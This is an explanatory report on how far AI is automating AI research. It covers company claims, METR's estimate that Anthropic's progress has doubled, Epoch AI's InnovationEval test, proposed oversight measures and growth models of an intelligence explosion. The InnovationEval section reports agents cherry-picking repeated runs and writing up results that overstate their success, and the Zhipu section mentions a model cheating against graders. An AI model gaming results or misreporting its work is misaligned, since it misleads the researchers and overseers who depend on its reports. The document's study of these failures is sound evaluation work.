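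In an interview at Davos for Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing*, Hassabis said Google was exploring whether models could "continue to learn out in the wild after you finish training them". This is a different goal from recursive self-improvement, though Axios uses that term for it. A model could learn about its users' work for years without getting any better at designing models, and a laboratory could achieve recursive self-improvement with models that learn nothing after training, as long as each one designed the next.

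Google's safety framework has two thresholds for AI research. A model reaches the first if using it makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it can fully automate, at a similar cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had reached neither. Gemini 4 has since replaced that model, so the report is weak evidence about Google's position now.

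Google's best published evidence of self-improving AI is still AlphaEvolve, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The company has published little about how much AI contributes to the rest of Gemini's development.

### Meta and the case for co-improvement

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in a July 2025 letter that the company had begun to see its AI systems improving themselves, slowly but undeniably, though he included no measurements.

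Two Meta researchers, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, think that AI improving itself without people is the wrong goal. Their paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), proposes "co-improvement" of AI and humans instead. Both have worked on self-improving AI, Weston on self-rewarding language models and Foerster on the first AI Scientist. The paper gives their own view, not company policy, and other Meta researchers have since worked on Hyperagents, programs that can edit all of their own code.

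In self-improvement, as Weston and Foerster use the term, people build a system that then improves itself with nobody in the loop. In co-improvement, people build the first system and keep doing research with it, so that they get better at research too. They give three main reasons to prefer this:

- Speed. AI can't yet do all of AI research, and people and AI are good at different things. Past breakthroughs often paired new data with a new method, as when researchers used ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, to train the neural network AlexNet. People found these combinations after many dead ends, and a good AI collaborator could shorten the search.
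- Steering. People who take part in every step can see where the research is going and correct it. An autonomous system told to "solve AI" might pursue a version of that goal that ignores human needs.
- Safety. People and AI could look for flaws in the AI together and develop ways to fix them.

AI already helps researchers write code, but Weston and Foerster regard its research skills as mostly a by-product of general training. They want developers to build benchmarks for collaboration on each stage of research, from choosing a problem to analysing errors, and then train models to do well on them. Developers improved AI's programming similarly.

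The argument about speed is plausible today but gets weaker as AI improves. Suppose an agent needs ten hours for one round of research and a researcher needs two hours to discuss and approve it. Removing the researcher would save a sixth of the time. If the agent became 100 times as fast, the round would take 2.1 hours, and removing the researcher would make the round 21 times as fast. Weston and Foerster expect AI to eventually surpass people "in all task metrics", so they would then have to rely on their other two reasons. Those may still be good, but a company in a race might not accept such a large delay.

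The training Weston and Foerster propose could also bring autonomous research closer, because an AI that can choose problems and design experiments with a person could probably do much of the same work alone. They accept that successful co-improvement would end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. They argue that people would have more chances to guide the process before then. That would be valuable, but they have no experiment comparing co-improvement with autonomous self-improvement.

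### xAI and Microsoft

In March 2026, Elon Musk said that at xAI, which develops the Grok models, "every successive model is built by the one before it" and people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop", according to the Associated Press. He added that the process was not yet fully automated, but might be by the end of the year and would be no later than 2027.

The first claim is probably true of xAI and most of its competitors in the weak sense that their models write code for later models. If Musk meant that each Grok model did most of the work of designing the next, the claim is much stronger, and xAI has published little that would let outsiders test it. The forecast also deserves some scepticism because of Musk's record. In 2019, for example, he predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year.

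Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, has a very different aim, "humanist superintelligence", which means advanced AI that serves people. In a 2025 essay, he described AI that is "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" and ruled out "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

These limits apply more clearly to the finished system than to how Microsoft develops it. A closed loop requires a great deal of autonomy, so it would be hard to reconcile with the essay. But agents could do most of Microsoft's research, with people approving each training run, and still produce a model with narrow uses and tight restrictions. Microsoft has published little about how much of this research its models do now.

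### How Zhipu's agent improved its serving system

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, described a more concrete case in September 2026. It wanted to run a new model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips. The chips had little memory and slow connections, some of the software it needed didn't exist, and the documentation was often so poor that engineers had to guess. According to *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (吕, 2026), an agent built on a related model, GLM-5.3, did most of the work.

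The agent could write the code, but it often got stuck because it couldn't identify the cause when something got worse. A test of the whole system took hours and might show only that throughput, the amount of text the system handles in a given time, had fallen by 20%. Zhipu's engineers therefore built what they call "dense feedback", a set of quick tests that the agent could run at any time. 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) lists three kinds, which check whether a calculation is correct, where time is spent, and which option is fastest under given conditions.

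The work went roughly like this:

1. Engineers set a goal and build the tests.
2. The agent uses the tests to trace a problem to a particular piece of code.
3. It proposes a cause and edits the code.
4. It tests the edit, starting with small checks, and uses the results to choose its next change.
5. Engineers review any high-risk change.

APPSO's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* describes three of the fixes:

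| Problem | Cause the agent found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations became less accurate as texts got longer | Rounding errors built up when the system combined results from different parts of the text | Higher accuracy, and an open-source project adopted the fix |
| Moving stored data added over 30% to the running time in some cases | A software lock kept the transfer from running alongside other work | The extra time fell below 1% |
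| A kernel for generating text was slow | It did the same calculation four times | The kernel ran 1.71 times as fast |

For the third fix, the agent used a library of general techniques it had compiled from reading expert-written kernels. 雷峰网's *深度解读：智谱为什么要在 Infra 层搞 RSI？* reports that the agent also adds successful techniques to this library. This could help the agent find later improvements, as heuristics may have done for EURISKO. However, Zhipu has not published a comparison with an agent without the library.

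Throughput roughly tripled in about two weeks. Zhipu says the cost of producing text came close to that on mainstream Nvidia chips. The system also processed more than 62 trillion tokens of real traffic in six days.

It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the agent. The first version of a system on unfamiliar chips is likely to be slow, which makes a large improvement easier. The three published fixes also can't explain the whole gain. The first improved accuracy, not speed. Even if the other two had sped up the entire system and their effects had multiplied, throughput would have risen only about 2.2 times. The rest must have come from other changes, such as storing numbers at lower precision to save memory. Zhipu hasn't separated the agent's contribution from its engineers'.

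People have recently made similar gains at Zhipu. 雷峰网 reports that the company bought Zhongke Jiahe earlier in the year and raised the efficiency of its computing two- to threefold. A threefold gain is therefore not by itself a sign of superhuman engineering, though the starting points were different, so this doesn't show that people would have matched the agent.

Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, said the company was still far from RSI but that "the smallest loop" already existed, in which a model improves the system and the system serves the model. However, GLM-5.3 improved a system for a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and neither model became more capable as a result. Faster serving could still help with training, because reinforcement learning requires a model to generate many attempts. Zhipu's team told 澎湃新闻 that the agent could not yet design and train the next model by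 itself (*智谱唐杰披露首个RSI进展*, 2026).

Zhipu also had a commercial reason to start with serving. After it released GLM-5 in February, usage rose tenfold and it ran out of spare compute within a week. It had to stop selling its main coding subscription for months. Some of the compute the agent saves will presumably go to serving customers rather than building a better agent.

### Zhipu's plan for "fully self-training" models

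Zhipu's larger goal is a method it calls "fully self-training". In a September stock exchange filing, which 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* describes, Zhipu defines this as training the next GLM model in environments that the previous one built. There are three parts:

- Data. Models generate training examples, partly through self-play, and then programs, other models and human spot checks filter them.
- Environments. Agents turn real tasks into exercises, attempt them, and write programs to check the answers.
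- Infrastructure. Models improve the software for training and serving, as in the work on GLM-5.3-Flash.

Zhipu expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion and to spend about 60% of it on self-training, the next GLM model and computing infrastructure. Outsiders can't tell how much will go to self-training. The amount of hardware in the plan counts against the claim that a self-improving AI would need little outside help.

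Zhipu has already tried part of the plan by having agents build environments for training GLM-5.3. SiliconANGLE reports that a separate "judge agent" checked that the tasks were solvable before GLM-5.3 attempted them. For some tasks, agents also built the graders. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu created each grader without showing it the reference solution, and used its verdicts only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

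This test is sensible because it would catch a grader that accepted everything. But a grader could pass it and still accept wrong answers that look finished, which reinforcement learning tends to find. Zhipu also studied how GLM-5.3 tried to cheat and took steps to prevent it.

Tang also wants to use the infrastructure work as training material. Each task the agent finishes already comes with tests, so the next model could practise on the same task and have its attempts graded with those tests. This would connect the serving work to the model's own abilities, a connection missing from the published results.

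Zhipu's managers think the hardest part of self-training will be self-judgement, since the model would have to decide when to stop training and correct its own mistakes. 字母榜's *智谱要用50亿美元织一张网* (2026) is sceptical, arguing that no company has achieved full self-training and that the method only automates more of the usual process unless each generation improves the next without human guidance. That standard seems fair, especially since self-training has tended to collapse in longer experiments. Zhipu's own plan includes human spot checks, so "fully" self-training is an exaggeration for now.

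### How MiniMax used M2.7 in its own development

MiniMax, a Shanghai company, calls M2.7 "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution". An internal version of M2.7 built a scaffold for research agents, with access to data, training environments and a memory that lasts between sessions. MiniMax describes how its reinforcement learning team uses the scaffold:

1. A researcher discusses an idea for an experiment with the agent.
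2. The agent looks for earlier work, prepares the data and starts the experiment.
3. While the experiment runs, the agent reads the logs, analyses the results and fixes bugs.
4. The researcher steps in for important decisions.

MiniMax says M2.7 can handle 30% to 50% of this workflow. The company doesn't explain whether that means a share of the time, the steps or something else. If it means time, an agent that did its share instantly would make research at most 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

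MiniMax also ran an experiment much like the Darwin Gödel Machine. M2.7 worked alone for more than 100 rounds to improve how well a model programs on an internal scaffold. In each round it studied failed attempts, planned a change, edited the scaffold, ran the tests, and kept or undid the change. It found better settings for how the model chooses its words, wrote more specific instructions, and added a check to detect when the agent was stuck repeating itself. Performance on MiniMax's internal tests rose by 30%.

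The 30% rise could be relative or in percentage points, so a score of 40, for example, could have become 52 or 70. MiniMax reports no results on separate tests, so some of the gain may come from fitting the scaffold to the tests it used. M2.7's weights did not change, and MiniMax doesn't say whether the improved scaffold made M2.7 better at finding further changes.

In another test, M2.7 entered 22 small machine learning competitions from OpenAI's MLE Bench Lite, where an AI earns medals by matching the scores of strong human entrants. After each attempt, it wrote notes and criticised its own work before trying again. MiniMax ran the test three times for 24 hours each. The best run won 15 medals, nine of them gold. M2.7's average medal rate was 66.6%, compared with 75.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. M2.7 can clearly do useful machine learning work, but MiniMax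 did not publish a run without the notes and self-criticism, so it is unclear how much these helped.

MiniMax expects AI development to move gradually towards full autonomy, with no human involvement in preparing data, training models or evaluating them. Its current workflow is close to what Weston and Foerster recommend, because researchers still supply the ideas and make the important decisions.

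### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check parts of Zhipu's account, because the fix that the open-source project adopted is public and the model's heavy use on public platforms is evidence that the serving system worked. MiniMax's figure of 30% to 50% is the closest equivalent to Anthropic's index among the six companies, but MiniMax has not published the sample of tasks or the method. Both companies chose which successes to describe, and Zhipu did so within days of announcing a plan to raise about $5 billion.

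Google and Microsoft may have automated more of their research and published less about it, so these accounts don't show that the Chinese companies are ahead. A better comparison would use the same sample of research tasks at every company, include the tasks where the AI failed, and record how much help people gave.

For now, such comparisons depend on what companies choose to reveal. Axios reports that researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that policymakers had little reliable information about the automation of AI research and relied too heavily on voluntary disclosures. The researchers recommended targeted reporting requirements but warned that badly designed ones could backfire.

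## Outside measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

In the autumn of 2026, two outside groups published measurements of AI's contribution to AI research that seem to conflict. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. A month earlier, Epoch AI reported that it had asked leading models to invent a new training method by themselves. The best attempt achieved 15% of the gain from a method that people had invented.

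### Uplift, acceleration and research without people

The two groups measured different things, and company surveys usually measure a third. Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Acceleration is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in an earlier period. AI's ability to do research alone is its ability to take a project from an idea to a working result without people.

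Speeding up one activity a lot can speed up research overall by only a little. Suppose testing an idea takes a researcher ten hours of work, half of it coding, followed by a ten-hour training run. If AI makes the coding four times as fast, it takes 1.25 hours instead of five, and the whole test takes 16.25 hours instead of 20, which is only 1.23 times as fast. The researcher could work on other ideas during the training run, but would then need more chips to test them. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute, and faster coding does little to speed up the growth in compute.

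### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

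The most unusual part of the access was the data on models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw these models' benchmark scores and the dates when most employees could start using them. A company can use a model to help build its successor before the public knows the model exists, so release dates alone are a misleading guide to the pace. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

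### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

Most of the team judged that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR said that 1.3 times or three times the old pace would not have been surprising.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Combining them is difficult because an old benchmark may be too easy for a new model and a new benchmark too hard for an old one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) shows how a similar index for mathematics handles this. It assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

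*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and a model two points better has an 88% chance. Fitting this formula to all the results at once puts models on one scale even if they took different tests.

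METR then compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. But the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The choice of assumption matters because nobody can directly measure how much harder one benchmark is than another. If the gap between an easy benchmark and a hard one is wider than assumed, models that have recently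 crossed it have improved more than their scores indicate.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The analysis using Anthropic's models alone may have understated their earlier scores, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so that including the others hides some of its progress. The first explanation would make the acceleration much less impressive, but the published data is not enough to tell which is right.

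The unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the usual rate of progress. Including the internal models makes that reading hard to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic publication, to 1.9.

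All these figures concern tasks whose answers a computer can check, and success on such tasks can overstate a model's usefulness. In a study described in METR's *Notes*, software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. This gap makes it harder to say what a doubled pace means outside benchmarks, but it doesn't necessarily exaggerate the acceleration, since it may have been just as large before October 2025.

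### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If this means 80% of the increase in pace, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its old level.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Hiring is a more plausible alternative explanation, and one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now tried far more of them with AI's help. METR thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025 but that AI had since become the main cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this point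 and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it.

The best objection comes from the earlier history of the same index. In 2024 developers began to release "reasoning models", which they had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started to rise 90% faster that April. In a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out that this first acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If each company sped up once, by about the same amount, Anthropic may simply have benefited from reasoning models later.

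On that reading, Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from a training method people had developed, so it would be little evidence of AI improving AI. This fits METR's own view of late 2025, and METR acknowledges that an unusually slow period before then could have inflated its estimate. It also explains why the pace seems to have stepped up once and then stayed roughly constant. Steadily growing help from AI might make the pace keep rising, although a year of noisy scores is probably too short to tell these patterns apart.

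METR disagrees about what is sustaining the pace now, and its most important reasons are not public.

### The redactions

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could tell readers what kind of evidence was missing and which conclusions depended on it, but not what the evidence showed.

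Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is credible, since a list of what makes its research faster would be valuable to competitors. But that reason applies most strongly to the most important evidence, so outsiders may face the same problem whenever a company's acceleration is real. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to demand the unredacted version, which would let someone outside the company check the evidence without giving it to other laboratories.

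Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up from AI was significant but had not reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same risk report gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible, although Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was accurate but did not show how close the estimate was to two, a figure that has consequences under Anthropic's own rules.

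### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic" acceleration

Those rules are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its commitments on how to handle dangerous capabilities. Since July 2026 the policy has included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

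- It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research.
- The change is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In the document it filed in early November to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. She bases this on METR's finding that progress is about twice as fast as before and its view that AI is now the main reason.

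This reading is reasonable, but not the only one. The main benchmark estimate is slightly below two, the policy requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, and METR's baseline period may have been slow for Anthropic. On the other hand, the words "plausibly due to AI" require much less than proof. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

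Cotra also argues that doubling the pace would require a far more than twofold uplift for researchers. The argument has three steps:

1. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and through better algorithms, which let a company get more from the same compute. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to speed up by more than a factor of two. For example, if each source used to supply half of the growth, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
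2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two are equally important and compute has not changed, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to sustain the faster pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

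Tenfold here means that AI is as useful as letting every researcher do everything ten times as fast, including thinking and talking to colleagues. Hiring ten times as many people would help less, because they would have to coordinate. An earlier Redwood Research post, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, used the same demanding definition and described even a fourfold uplift as very unlikely.

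Cotra notes that ten is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October. This is weak support because the figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji on Slack, and METR gave it little weight. The three steps are better seen as a consistency check. Anyone who believes that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace should also believe in a very large uplift, so finding that uplift implausible is a reason to doubt the doubling.

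### What eight times as much code implies

Surveys are a poor way to tell whether the uplift is that large. In a survey by METR (2026), people reported that AI made them work a median of three times as fast, but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found that Anthropic's staff survey had too few participants and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk in question was very low.

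Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate uplift from the eightfold rise in merged code that Anthropic had reported. Kwa (2026) asks what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. The simplest model treats research output *Y* as a product of code *c* and everything else *o*:

*Y* = *c*^*β* × *o*^(1 − *β*)

*β* is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before they had AI. If *β* is 0.5, producing eight times as much code with everything else unchanged multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

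This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and reading results. Kwa therefore varied how well one can replace the other, and found that the answer barely changed:

| How well code replaces other work | Code per hour of coding | Share of time spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times as much | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately | 8 times as much | 50% | 2.83 |
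| Well | 4.8 times as much | 83% | 2.91 |

All three rows are consistent with eight times as much code. In the last row, for instance, researchers produce 4.8 times as much code per hour and spend 83% of their time coding instead of 50%, and 4.8 × 83/50 is about 8. If extra code were useful only with a matching increase in other work, researchers whose other work had not sped up could use at most twice as much code, however fast AI wrote it. They merged eight times as much, which suggests that they found uses for the extra code.

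Some of the code written with AI may not be very valuable. Kwa mentions tools that METR's staff now build because it is easy, such as a program that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial with programmers, code written with AI was roughly 1.8 times as long, with a wide margin of error. Correcting for this extra length, and for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. That range may be too low, because the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

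Kwa's and Cotra's estimates are far apart. Under Cotra's square-root rule, an uplift of 2.8 would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast. If half of all progress comes from larger training runs, overall progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast, a pace that METR said would not surprise it. Kwa's figure is for the spring and Cotra's is for the autumn, when Anthropic had better models, so some of the difference may be real growth in uplift. But uplift would have had to more than triple in about half a year to explain the whole difference, so a combination of smaller errors in both estimates seems more likely.

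### InnovationEval and the method that agents could not find

In Epoch AI's test, InnovationEval, AI models did the research without people. Owen and Bye chose a recent human invention that the models could not have learned about and tested whether the models could find something as good. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Post-training is the stage after a base model has learned from its main body of text.

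In the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each started with a strong existing method and 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars. Each had to develop a new post-training method that scored better. The agents had no internet access and had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop, all without help.

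By a generous measure, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying methods it already knew. Its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only legitimate improvements, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents reported more success than they had. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so this can make a useless method look good. If that variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of five identical runs will be about 1.2 points above the average. Their written reasoning shows that both agents recognised the problem, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5's final write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing,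 and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that did very little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they were based on.

This is worse for automated research than a failure reported as one, because someone has to check every result. The AI Scientist, which used much weaker models, had similar faults, so better models alone have not removed them.

Newer models still did not match the SDPO paper's results, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra came closest with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it did not credit. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. So the agents had trouble carrying out research ideas as well as coming up with them, even though they are very good at ordinary programming.

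The test covers only one invention, and only two models had a fair chance at it. The comparison also favours people, because SDPO is a human project that worked, and many human projects with the same budget fail and go unpublished. Owen and Bye expect agents to improve quickly, and say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

### How a laboratory can speed up with agents that fail alone

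METR's assessment is consistent with these failures. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration METR describes is what Anthropic achieves when people choose the ideas and AI helps to test them.

A team might have 20 ideas for improving a model, of which two will work. If each takes two days to implement, the team can test ten in 20 days and will on average find one that works. If agents cut the implementation to one day, the team can test all 20 in the same time and find both. The team makes progress twice as fast, even though the agents have invented nothing, as long as it has enough chips for the extra experiments. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers test their most promising ideas first.

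Researchers also limit the damage from misleading reports, because they usually know roughly what result to expect from an experiment they proposed and can ask for another run if the improvement looks too good. This check is missing when an agent works alone for 3,000 processor-hours.

METR's index also favours tasks on which progress is easiest to measure. In April 2026 Epoch AI found acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Those three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth showed no acceleration. It tests models on unusual machine learning problems, with only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Models can therefore improve very fast on the index while remaining poor at open-ended research.

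Compared with METR's assessment, InnovationEval more directly tests whether a seed AI could manage with little outside help, and the agents failed it.

### What companies and governments could measure instead

METR had unusual access but still had to guess how much of the acceleration came from AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would give evaluators more evidence. No single measure is reliable, so the paper recommends using several that can correct for each other's weaknesses.

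Some measures track the extent of automation. Data on how researchers divide their time would help directly with Kwa's calculation, because the three rows of the table above predict very different shares of time spent coding: 17%, 50% and 83%. Other measures include the number of researchers, how a company distributes its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour. The most rigorous option is a randomised trial that compares the results of people and AI on the same work. Such trials are getting harder to run. METR found that programmers in a later study liked using AI too much to go without it.

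Other measures track oversight, meaning how well people understand the research and can still control it. Companies could record when AI makes high-stakes decisions, what agents have permission to do, how often AI tries to subvert its instructions, and how many of its errors get past human review. Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare the speeds of safety and capabilities research. AI may speed up safety research less because safety is harder to measure.

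Many of these figures are commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of them confidentially and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. The totals would hide which company had sped up, but might still reveal that one had.

Public competitions provide evidence that companies can't redact. METR has classified the human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, in which Recursive's system cut the record by 2.8%. Two METR researchers have also looked for faster rates of discovery in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. Anyone can see who improved the speedrun record and by how much, but the rate of improvement is harder to interpret because further savings get harder as the obvious ones run out. A steady rate could mean that agents are contributing nothing, or that they are contributing just enough to offset the increasing difficulty.

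## Whether the gains feed on themselves

METR estimates that the pace of Anthropic's progress has doubled, but this is a single increase. An intelligence explosion requires each gain to bring the next one sooner, and Good gave no reason why it would. Researchers have argued about this since 2008, at first in words and later with growth models that express much of the disagreement as one number, *r*.

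### One machine or many firms

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the question for several weeks on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, too fast for anyone else to catch up. In ordinary research, discoveries accumulate while the researchers' brains stay the same, but an AI that redesigned its own thinking would also improve the mind making the discoveries. Yudkowsky expected such a process either to level off or to shoot upwards, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

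Hanson also thought that machines might make the world economy double in weeks or months instead of every 15 years or so. But he expected many firms to speed up together. Most innovations are small, and firms buy or copy each other's, so a lone AI rewriting itself would have to compete with everyone else's combined improvements. He also agreed with Lenat that programs like EURISKO learned slowly mainly because they knew so little.

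So far the industry looks more like what Hanson described, since several companies use similar methods and the leaders are usually only months apart. This doesn't settle the debate, because none of these companies has shown a closed loop.

Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) narrowed the dispute to the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission causes fewer than one more on average and grows if it causes more than one. He also considered evidence from human evolution, in which brains kept growing even though they use a lot of energy. This suggests that returns to better brains did not fall off sharply, although evolution, rather than the brains themselves, made the improvements. Yudkowsky called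 for formal models and did not settle on a figure for the returns.

### A growth model for AI research

Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, use a model that economists developed for innovation in general. Researchers at Epoch AI use it too. It has three main quantities:

- Software efficiency, *A*, rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, better algorithms raised *A* about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is a doubling roughly every nine months.
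- Research effort, *R*, combines the work of people, the work of AI and the compute for experiments.
- Diminishing returns, *β*, measure how much harder it gets to find improvements as *A* rises.

In a simple version of the model, the growth rate of *A* is proportional to

*R* / *A*^*β*

If *β* is 0.5, then each time efficiency doubles, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. The ratio *r* is 1/*β*, and it gives the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort. With *r* at 2, a laboratory that doubled its effort every year would eventually double its efficiency twice a year. (The full model also allows for researchers duplicating each other's work.)

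Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and that doubling software efficiency also doubles the research effort those chips can supply. *R* is then proportional to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to

*A* / *A*^*β* = *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

The exponent is positive only if *r* is greater than 1. In that case a higher *A* brings faster growth. If *r* is exactly 1, growth stays at the same rate, and if *r* is below 1, it slows down. Each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the later ones take this long:

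| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 16.2 months | 21.7 | 29.3 | 174 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 9.5 | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 8.5 months | 6.0 | 4.2 | 0.5 |

If *r* stayed at 2, an infinite number of doublings would fit into about 41 months. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* would have to fall at some point. How far software can improve before then matters as much as the value of *r* today.

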